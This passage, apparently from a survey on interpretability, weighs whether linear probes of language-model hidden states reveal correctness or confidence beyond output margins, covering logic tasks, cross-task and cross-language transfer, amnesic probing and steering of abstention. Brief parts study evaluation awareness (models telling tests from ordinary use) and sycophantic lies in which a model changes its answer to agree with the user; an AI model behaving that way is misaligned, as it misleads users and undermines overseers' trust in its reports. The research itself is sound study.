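In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced a verdict from the hidden state to the answer. They used 600 logic problems, made from 30 argument patterns in 20 subject areas. Each prompt listed the premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 candidate conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, such as an added negation or two swapped names.

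Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered YES to all 1,200, so it was right exactly 50% of the time. A linear probe, always tested on a pattern of argument that was absent from its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. But the output margin, with no training, had an AUROC of 0.887. The information was therefore still present near the end of the model and was lost only when the model turned the margin into a word, because the margin averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero and was never negative.

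Villuri and colleagues then fitted a new threshold for the margin on 29 patterns of argument and applied it to the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. They moved the average margin to almost exactly zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while the margin's AUROC hardly changed (0.880 without the examples and 0.893 with them).

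The wording of the prompt also moves the threshold. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's ability to rank conclusions varied much less. The 0.6B model already had a strong bias towards YES before preference training, which rewards models for answers that people like and so might be expected to cause such a bias.

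The probe's lead almost vanished in larger models. The leads in the table come from unrounded figures.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
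| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free answers because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. Its margin was still good on those questions. The probe's leads of 0.010 and 0.008 are only just statistically distinguishable from zero. The probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong, so it did add some information.

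Part of the signal comes from plausibility rather than logic, because an edited conclusion often sounds less plausible. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. For invalid conclusions that merely swapped the roles of two things, it reached only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the small model must do some real checking. But a trained probe can give plausibility more weight than the last layer does, which may partly explain the lead of 0.076.

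### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, the margin and the probe together can narrow down the reason. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three diagnoses:

- **Miscalibrated:** the margin separates right from wrong, but the threshold is in the wrong place. Moving it repairs the answers, and nobody needs access to the hidden states.
- **Concealed:** a probe separates right from wrong, but the margin does not. The last layer misses the direction that carries the verdict, so moving the threshold won't help.
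- **Absent:** neither the margin nor the probe does much better than chance. A linear probe then has nothing to recover, although a nonlinear one might, as in the earlier example of two bits and a comparison.

The 0.6B model's failure on the logic problems is mostly miscalibration, though its hidden states also contain slightly more information than its output. One case fits none of the three. When the 4B model had to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for supported and "A" for unsupported, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one order of the options, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. Reversing the sign would fix this, but changing the threshold would not.

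Villuri and colleagues built a task about an ant in a maze to test whether the comparison can also give a negative result. The prompt lists the ant's moves on a grid, such as three units left and two units up, and proposes a final position. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone doesn't show whether it is correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, and they count the signal as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

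The short-path results fit poorly with the general claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output. On the logic problems, the margin beat chance by 83% as much as the probe did. On the short paths it beat chance by only 43% as much, even though the maze removes the plausibility cue. At least in a small model that can partly do a task, much of what a probe finds may never reach the output.

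### A verdict and confidence in it

These experiments measure the model's yes-or-no verdict on a conclusion it was given, whereas a correctness probe scores the model's own answer. The two happen to coincide for the 0.6B model because it always answered YES, so it was right exactly when the conclusion was valid. The margin therefore ranked its right answers above its wrong ones with the same AUROC of 0.887.

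When a model uses both YES and NO, its verdict score differs from its confidence. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 would both express high confidence, the first in YES and the second in NO, while a score near 0.5 would express doubt. Confidence is then the distance between the margin and the threshold. The 8B model's margin separates valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.980, but that figure doesn't measure how well the distance separates the model's right answers from its few wrong ones.

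Open questions have no single margin. Researchers often use the probability of the whole answer instead, but this also depends on the answer's length and wording. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT gave the true sentence "Jennifer Aniston is a female person" a much lower probability than the false sentence "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". A probe that beats such a score is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge. P(True) is a better benchmark because it asks the model to judge whether an answer is true, and it was the best output score in all of Gekhman and colleagues' comparisons. However, it requires a second prompt, so it may also use computation that the model had not done when it first answered.

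### What the visible answer gives away

Villuri and colleagues began with the more usual design, in which the model writes its own conclusion and a probe predicts whether a grader will accept it. They compared the probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible text, such as its length, its format and whether it looked complete. When they graded by matching keywords, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.870 on new data and the probe had 0.856. With more careful grades from two language models, the ten features reached 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe reached 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible without looking inside the model. For predictions made before the model answered, four features of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises, also predicted the grade better than every probe.

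A match between the probe's score and the margin suggests that the model has formed the score, because the model's own weights produce the margin. But a probe that only detects sentence fragments in the visible text is no evidence of an internal judgement, since any reader can notice them.

Length is the simplest such cue. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often did as well as much more elaborate detectors. But length doesn't explain all of a probe's performance. In Rathmayr and colleagues' data on unsupported claims, length had an AUROC of 0.664, and comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.881. For finding individual hallucinated words, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that 33 features computed without the writing model's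 hidden states did better alone than combined with those states.

The way a data set is built can also reveal the answer to a probe. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six data sets, four of which put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of those four, a simple measure of word similarity reached an AUROC of 0.98. On HaluBench, a set of freely written answers, the same measure was at chance, but two kinds of trained probe reached about 0.91, so they must have used something besides word similarity. On RAGTruth, the other freely written set, no method clearly beat chance. Rathmayr and colleagues reached their 0.894 on RAGTruth, so the failure in *PARALLAX* probably reflects the 500 responses and the methods it compared more than the hidden states.

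### Giving the output the same training

A fairer test fits the output to the same labels as the probe. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) did this in *Confidence Without Cause* for a related target, whether a model's confidence depends on irrelevant details. One of their physics problems gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the area of the laboratory floor, and asks for the kinetic energy. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules for all four floor areas, but its probability for that answer was almost two thirds lower when the floor was 80 square metres than when it was 10. They wrote 155 such families of four prompts and called a family sensitive if the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65.

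A probe on the hidden state before the answer predicted which families were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. The main output baseline was the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. A classifier trained on the same labels, with this entropy as its input, reached 0.727. The difference of 0.033 had a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the test did not show that either method was better. It also did not show that they are equal, because 135 families are too few to detect a difference of this size. The probe had a slightly better Brier score (0.204 against 0.214), and the entropy baseline had the lower calibration error.

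If the probe had been compared only with a classifier on the words of the prompt, which scored 0.651, it would have seemed to find a good deal of information available nowhere else. The result shows how much the choice of baseline matters, but it doesn't show where a correctness probe gets its score, because the target here is not correctness. Sarfati and colleagues had a similar result for forecasts by GLM-4.7-Flash. Their probe's AUROC was 0.055 higher than the AUROC of the model's stated confidence, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.111, and they treat the probe's benefit for this model as mainly better calibration. For the larger GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also improved the ranking.

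### Agreement and surplus

The clearest match between a probe and an output comes from medicine. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, asked four open models whether proposed answers to exam questions were medically correct. Their probe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of token entropy or agreement among sampled answers, but it only matched that of the model's own probability of "Yes" at the same point in the same prompt. The simplest explanation is that the models compute the verdict themselves and the probe detects it before they output it.

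Equal AUROCs don't prove that the model's output already carries the probe's score, because two equally good scores can make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities from a probe and from GPT-J's output on science questions. The output alone was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the average 90.5%, so each had information that the other lacked. An argument from equal AUROCs therefore also requires checking that the two scores agree question by question.

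The part of the output that the probe matches also matters. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed pictures to models that accept images and asked whether a certain object was present. Probes on the hidden states could recover nearly everything about the scene, including the colours of objects that the question had not mentioned. The scores for "Yes" and "No" kept mainly what could change the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. But probes given the scores of many more tokens could again recover irrelevant details, such as the object's material. A match with the margin is therefore good evidence that the model has extracted the score, while a match with a classifier fitted to hundreds of output scores is weaker evidence, because that classifier can pick up cues the model does not use, just as a probe on the hidden states can.

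Even if the probe's score matches the model's margin between YES and NO, that shows only that the model uses the quantity to choose between those two answers. Steering experiments could test whether the model also hedges or checks its work when the margin is small.

When a probe beats the margin, the model may have computed something that its last layer doesn't use, as the short maze paths suggest, or the probe may have added up cues that the model never combines. AUROC can't distinguish these cases, but a score that the model had computed for general use should remain useful on other kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues tested each of their probes on data sets it had not been trained on. Most still did better than chance, but they rarely beat the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so most of their advantage did not carry over.

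## Whether one probe works across tasks, prompts and languages

Researchers test premise 5, that one stable state marks the model's uncertainty across tasks, by training a probe on one kind of question and applying it unchanged to another. A probe that computes its score from the quirks of one data set, such as names that happened to go with wrong answers, should fail on data without those quirks, so successful transfer is evidence that the probe reads its score from the model. A probe that reads a general confidence state should work wherever the model is in that state, so failure is evidence that the probe computed its score from local cues.

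Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred poorly, which counts against premise 5. Other results are more favourable to it, but the reasoning from transfer to the premise has gaps whether the probes transfer well or poorly.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

The best-known failure of transfer involves probes for truth rather than confidence. Probes like Azaria and Mitchell's do poorly on negated sentences. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt these probes on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. Probes trained only on plain statements were right 37% to 41% of the time on negated scientific facts, so reversing their verdicts would have been more accurate. Adding the plain scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to between 53% and 60%.

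A probe trained to detect truth may instead detect a property that coincides with truth in the data, such as "true and commonly believed". Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better data could rule out every such property, because people can label only statements whose truth is clear to them.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that whether a probe trained on simple statements also works on negated ones depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other such sentences from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on sentences with "not" was close to 0, meaning it almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. *Truth Is Universal* had earlier reported 94% accuracy on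 simple statements with a classifier designed to handle negation. The classifier used two directions, a general one and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction dominates in early layers and fades later, while the general one grows.

A researcher who probed only an early layer would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model has no general representation of truth. Probing too early a layer doesn't explain the original failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their probes were small neural networks and may have fitted the training subjects too closely.

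### From trivia to arithmetic

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether a direction that predicts correctness transfers to other question sets. For each of six open models, they used trivia questions to find the direction in the model's hidden states before it answers, then used it to score five other question sets. For comparison, they trained a text classifier on the same correctness grades, using vectors from an OpenAI embedding model. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

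| Test questions | Trivia direction | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The direction also worked on other facts and, more surprisingly, on sums like 5 plus 2. It failed only on word problems, which take several steps, so numbers alone don't explain the failure.

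The text classifier beat the direction on trivia for five of the six models, but did worse on people, cities and sums for all six. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction captures the model's own competence and not the wording of the question. But the comparison is uneven, because the classifier has 3,072 weights fitted to the trivia grades, while the direction is just the difference between two averages. The simpler method may transfer better whatever its input.

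Familiarity could also explain much of the transfer. Among the birth years Mistral got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. If the direction tracks how well known a name is, it will work on trivia, cities and people, and perhaps also on sums if small, common numbers count as familiar.

Some models replied "I don't know" even though they were strongly prompted to answer. Their scores for these questions were consistently lower than for questions they attempted and got wrong. The researchers had marked both as wrong, so the grades alone can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence in the study that the direction is related to confidence, but an obscure name in the question might cause both the low score and the reply.

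### When only the threshold moves

A probe may seem to fail on new data even though it still ranks examples well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also turned each direction into a yes-or-no classifier, with a threshold chosen on the training data. For Ministral-8B, the direction trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities, but the classifier's accuracy was exactly 50%. When they trained on cities instead, accuracy was 77%.

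The new training changed both the direction and the threshold, but a short calculation shows that the threshold mattered more. The reported accuracies evidently give right and wrong answers equal weight, since all six models score about 50% on GSM8K although they solve between 11% and 44% of its problems. If A is the highest accuracy of this kind that any threshold can reach, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − 2(1 − A)²

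An AUROC of 0.84 means that some threshold gives an accuracy of at least 72%. Moving the threshold alone would have recovered most of the lost accuracy.

On GSM8K, the trivia direction's ranking fails, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Classifiers trained on GSM8K reached 65% to 67%, so the hidden states contain some information about success that the trivia direction misses.

### Features that survive a change of data

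*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of probe input on seven question sets of three kinds: short factual answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. The table shows AUROC for linear probes on Qwen3-8B, tested on question sets they were not trained on, either of the same kind as the training set or of another kind.

| Input to the probe | Same kind | Another kind |
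|---|---|---|
| Last layer's hidden state at the end of the answer | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Share of attention paid to the prompt | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Probes that read hidden states transferred well between data sets of the same kind but badly between different kinds. Probes that read internal variance lost almost no performance when transferred. Internal variance consists of two measures of how much the model's vectors differ from layer to layer, plus the entropy of its output probabilities.

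The score that transferred best complicates the argument from transfer, because the researchers calculate it from all the layers and average it over the finished answer. It is not a direction in any hidden state, and the model can't have used it while answering. It may just be a side effect of processing hard questions. The finding only partly held on Gemma-3-12B, where hidden states again lost much of their lead on other kinds of question but the order of the inputs changed considerably. The individual measures of variation were also unstable, and on the same test questions, probes trained on different data sets sometimes gave nearly opposite rankings.

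Srey and colleagues then applied probes trained on all seven sets to individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The probes could still pick out false claims to some extent, though in several subjects they did hardly better than chance. Features from a different model, which had only read the claims, were often about as good as features from the model that wrote them. A probe's score can therefore remain informative on a very different task without depending on any internal state of the model that wrote the claims.

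### From French to five other languages

In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained correctness probes on a model's answers to French questions and applied them to five other languages. Each probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all layers, then a weighted sum of the entries in the resulting vector. The table compares the AUROC of the French probe with that of a probe trained on the test language, using Qwen3-8B's hidden states from the end of the answer. MKQA contains short factual questions, and Global-MMLU contains exam questions.

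| Test language | MKQA, French probe | MKQA, own-language probe | Global-MMLU, French probe | Global-MMLU, own-language probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The French probe beat chance in every language. Across all language pairs, ranking got worse as linguistic distance increased, although on MKQA the French probe did better in Russian than in English. It did poorly in Japanese, but a Japanese probe reached 0.87 there and the probability the model assigned to its own answer reached 0.81, so the poor result was not due to missing information.

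Kyriakou and colleagues found that calibration, by contrast, transferred best between languages in which the model was about equally accurate. They suggest that a change in accuracy makes the probe's scores too high or too low, but this can be only part of the explanation. On Global-MMLU, Qwen was right 27% of the time in French and 22% in Russian, a difference that should shift any score by at most 0.07, yet calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.42. Russian text probably moves the hidden state along the probe's direction whether or not the answer is right.

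Transfer between languages is an easier test than it sounds, because the questions are translations of one another. A probe that had learned to give chemistry questions low scores could do the same in Russian, as long as the model represents chemistry similarly in both languages. A stricter test would use questions that the model answers correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other. Once each language's average score is subtracted, a probe that detects only the topic would score the two versions about equally, while one that tracks the model's confidence should usually give the correctly answered version a higher score.

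### How far a direction depends on wording

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies evaluation awareness, which is whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. The usual method takes the average hidden state for prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average for prompts that sound like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, which gives 36 pairs, and kept the task text identical.

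Two directions built from the same pair of wordings on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. Whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested also depended on the wording, with the correlation between score and size across four models ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. A classifier that used only the words of the test prompts also separated the two classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993.

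These figures don't apply directly to confidence. In Noël's experiment, the wording defines the two classes, so changing it changes what the direction separates. In most correctness experiments, right and wrong answers follow the same instructions, so any constant effect of the wording cancels when the average for one class is subtracted from the average for the other. Wording can still matter if it changes how the model processes a question. Poulis and colleagues found that telling a model to assess whether a statement is correct changed the truth direction and how well it generalised. Srey and colleagues found that probes on multiple-choice questions usually did worst when the prompt asked for one sentence of reasoning before the answer.

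The study gives a good reason to test a correctness probe under several wordings. A new prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as in Simhi and colleagues' experiments, so the probe's scores need not stay constant. They should fall when rewording makes the model less reliable and stay the same when it does not.

### Why failure to transfer is ambiguous

Suppose the hidden state has an entry a that falls when the model can't recall a fact, and an entry b that falls when it loses track of a calculation. Entry a is constant on mathematics problems, and b is constant on trivia. A probe trained on trivia puts its weight on a, so it gives every mathematics problem the same score and has an AUROC of 0.5 on those problems. If the model uses both entries to decide when to hedge, it has two local confidence signals, as in the earlier example of chemistry and chess, and the trivia probe reads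 only a.

Another possibility is that a general signal exists and training missed it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this for truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five types of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four. But they had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction existed and that the narrower probes had not found it.

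However, joint training can succeed without any general state, as the example of a and b shows. A probe trained on trivia and mathematics together will learn the sum a + b, which works on both. This sum is one direction, but only the probe adds the two signals. Testing for a general state requires leaving a whole kind of question, such as code, out of the training data. A general confidence entry would work on code, while a + b would work only if code happened to involve a or b. Liu and colleagues (2024), whom Poulis and colleagues cite, found that probes trained on a single task failed on other tasks, but that training on more than 40 data sets improved generalisation.

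Ying and colleagues also showed that general and domain-specific signals can coexist, so successful transfer doesn't rule out domain-specific ones. After removing four directions that worked in every domain, they still found directions that worked well in one domain but performed close to chance in others.

Some researchers compare the directions themselves. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found that correctness directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, and offers this as the reason probes fail to transfer. Most of the directions that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from their smaller data sets were also nearly at right angles. But two such directions can give identical scores. If two entries of the hidden state always hold the same confidence value, one probe may use only the first and another only the second. Their weights have a cosine similarity of 0, although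 they read the same quantity. A better measure takes into account how the hidden states vary:

**w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₂ / √(**w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₁ · **w**₂ᵀΣ**w**₂)

where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the test data. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. In Ying and colleagues' data, it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

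### Results that would separate the explanations

The AUROC of a transferred probe doesn't settle which explanation is right, but a further experiment often could.

| Explanation | Old probe's ranking on the new task | Further result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| General confidence state | Good | A probe trained on many tasks also works on a kind left out, and beats outside probes there |
| Shared difficulty cues | Good | Probes on another model's hidden states transfer equally well |
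| Separate local confidence signals | Poor | A self-probe trained on the new task beats outside probes |
| Shifted threshold | Good, but badly calibrated | Refitting only the probe's constant restores calibration |

Part of this evidence exists for mathematical word problems. The trivia direction fails on GSM8K, while a direction trained on GSM8K does moderately well. Ashuach and colleagues found that self-probes had no advantage over outside probes in mathematics at the end of the question, so the direction trained on GSM8K may detect only how hard a problem is rather than a separate mathematical confidence signal.

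## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe that works on every kind of question may still have found something that the model never uses. Premise 6 of the argument is that the information affects what the model does, which the stricter accounts of representation also require. To test this premise, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the model then hedges, declines to answer or revises its answer more or less often.

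### Information that networks don't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether networks encode only what their task requires. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

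Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been learned from a large body of text. When networks trained on the ordinary data started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. A language model's general training could similarly leave information in the hidden state about how obscure a question is, whether or not the model uses that information when it answers.

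Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a direct test of whether a model uses a property. If it does, removing that property from its hidden states should make it worse at its task. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions the probe used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered hidden states to BERT's last layer and counted how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

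BERT was right about 94% of the time before any removal. All the figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
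| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes found phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy barely correlated with how much removing the property harmed predictions, although six points are too few to measure a correlation well. The first row also shows why the control is necessary. BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 of them ruins the predictions regardless of which ones are deleted.

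A model may still use a property even if removing it has no effect. Elazar and colleagues altered only the last layer, and they suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries only in earlier layers. The effect also depends on the task. In the test above, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

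### When the answer and the score depend on the same components

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, used interventions to find out which parts of a model a confidence probe depends on. They trained linear probes to predict the share of 32 sampled answers that were right, as in Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK). The probes used the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question. The researchers then ran factual questions, such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", through eight open models in three ways:

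1. In the clean run, the model received the question as written.
2. In the corrupted run, zeros replaced the vectors for the name, so the model could not tell whom the question was about.
3. In each restored run, the name was still missing, but the researchers put back the clean run's hidden state at one layer and one token position.

Let m be the probability that the model gives to the first token of the right answer, and p the probe's score. If both depend on the same components, restoring a hidden state should bring them back by the same proportion:

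(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

For example, if restoring a hidden state brings the right answer halfway back, it should also bring the score halfway back. In most cases this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in m between restored locations. Restoring early layers at the name and later layers at the last token produced most of the recovery in both quantities.

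A second experiment switched off one part of a layer at a time. Switching off the parts that mattered most for accuracy also tended to change the probe's score most. The match was looser, with a median of 33% of the variation explained, but better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set. Teplica and colleagues conclude that the same circuits produce a model's answers and its uncertainty, at least when it recalls facts. They call this "uncertainty introspection".

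The results count against the idea that the probe's score comes from a separate part of the model that assesses the question without trying to answer it, but they don't show that the model has a confidence state. Recalling a fact changes many things in the last hidden state, including which answer it favours, by how much, and how familiar the name is. Zeroing the name removes all of these and restoring it brings them all back, so the score of a probe that detected any one of them would recover along with the answer, even if the model didn't use what the probe detected. The experiment also changes only what comes before the score, and never changes the hidden state along the direction the probe reads to see what depends on it.

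The exceptions are more informative. When the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the hidden state at "Google" raised the probe's score but lowered the probability of the right answer, also "Google", below its level in the corrupted run. A probe that detected either a familiar name or the model's certainty about some other answer would behave this way. When a model was confidently wrong, the probe's score sometimes seemed to follow the components behind the wrong answer, as we would expect from a measure of confidence but not from a measure of truth. However, Teplica and colleagues left out questions on which the right answer had a probability of 5% or less, since there was no right answer to restore. The main analysis therefore doesn't cover the confident errors that would best separate confidence from correctness.

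### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Answering a trivia question doesn't require confidence, but deciding whether to answer it might. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied this decision with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. The study had four phases:

1. The model had to pick one of the four answers. The researchers took the probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions, as its confidence.
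2. The model could also choose a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.
3. The researchers steered the model's hidden states towards high or low confidence while it faced the same choice.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest was 69%, up from 64% when it had to answer everything. The researchers compared its first-phase confidence with three other predictors of when it would abstain: how often it got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled, how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question, and ten features of the question's wording. When all the predictors were considered together, confidence had a standardised effect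 of 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor.

Confidence alone still left most of the variation unexplained, lowering the average penalty for predicting abstention by only 11%. For at least one model, Google's open Gemma 3 27B, difficulty still helped to predict abstention after the researchers accounted for confidence.

A correlation can't show that confidence causes abstention, so the third phase intervened on Gemma's hidden states. For each question, the researchers calculated

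margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

They averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token for 25 high-margin questions, subtracted the average for 25 low-margin questions, and used the difference as a steering vector. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They then added or subtracted the vector on 500 other questions, at a strength of 1.5% to 6% of the hidden state's usual size.

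Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, a shift in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence accounted for 26%.

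This is much stronger evidence for premise 6 than any correlation, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its willingness to answer changed a great deal. It is less clear that they changed its confidence. In the high-margin group, Gemma gave its best answer an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining 0.12. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The vector therefore separates questions on which abstaining was unlikely from questions on which it was almost as likely as the best answer. Adding the vector may partly raise or lower the probability of abstaining directly, whatever the model's confidence in its answer.

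The mediation analysis doesn't remove this doubt, because it measures shifted confidence as the change in the same margin. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained when the margin was negative and answered when it was positive. Finding that steering changes abstention by changing the margin is therefore close to finding that it does so by changing which option is most probable. Confidence in the best answer did rise as the probability of abstaining fell, but partly because the probabilities of the five options must add up to 1.

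There are still reasons to think that confidence is involved. Steering worked best around the middle of the network, well before the layers that determine the output, and the researchers had balanced the two groups so that the vector would not favour a particular answer number. A cleaner test would build the vector from the first phase and check whether it also changed how often the model abstained. That phase had no fifth option to abstain, so the option could not have shaped the vector. Kumaran and colleagues used the second phase because steering vectors usually come from the context where they are used. Another weakness is that their main comparison is with unsteered runs rather than with random vectors of the same length.

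In the fourth phase, the researchers varied the confidence threshold for answering instead of the hidden states. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its first-phase confidence affected abstention about as much as the threshold did. But it was far too cautious, since at 80% confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. They also dropped Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Whether a model acts on its confidence evidently depends on the model and the prompt.

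### What a correctness probe would have found there

The steering vector differs from a correctness probe's direction, and the study gives some evidence on how the two are related. At the token where steering worked, a linear probe explained 58% of the variation in Gemma's confidence. A probe for whether the answer was right reached an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the confidence itself.

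The researchers also asked Gemma, in a separate prompt, to rate its confidence in words from "No chance" to "Almost certain". After they controlled for this stated confidence and for the confidence derived from the output, the remaining information about correctness in the hidden state predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance. Gemma seems to have declined questions when it was unsure, and further signs that an answer was wrong had no visible effect. A correctness probe uses those signs to improve its predictions, so its score may diverge from the quantity that governs abstention.

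In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the confidence derived from the output, although it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a score that predicts correctness less well can be more closely tied to what a model does.

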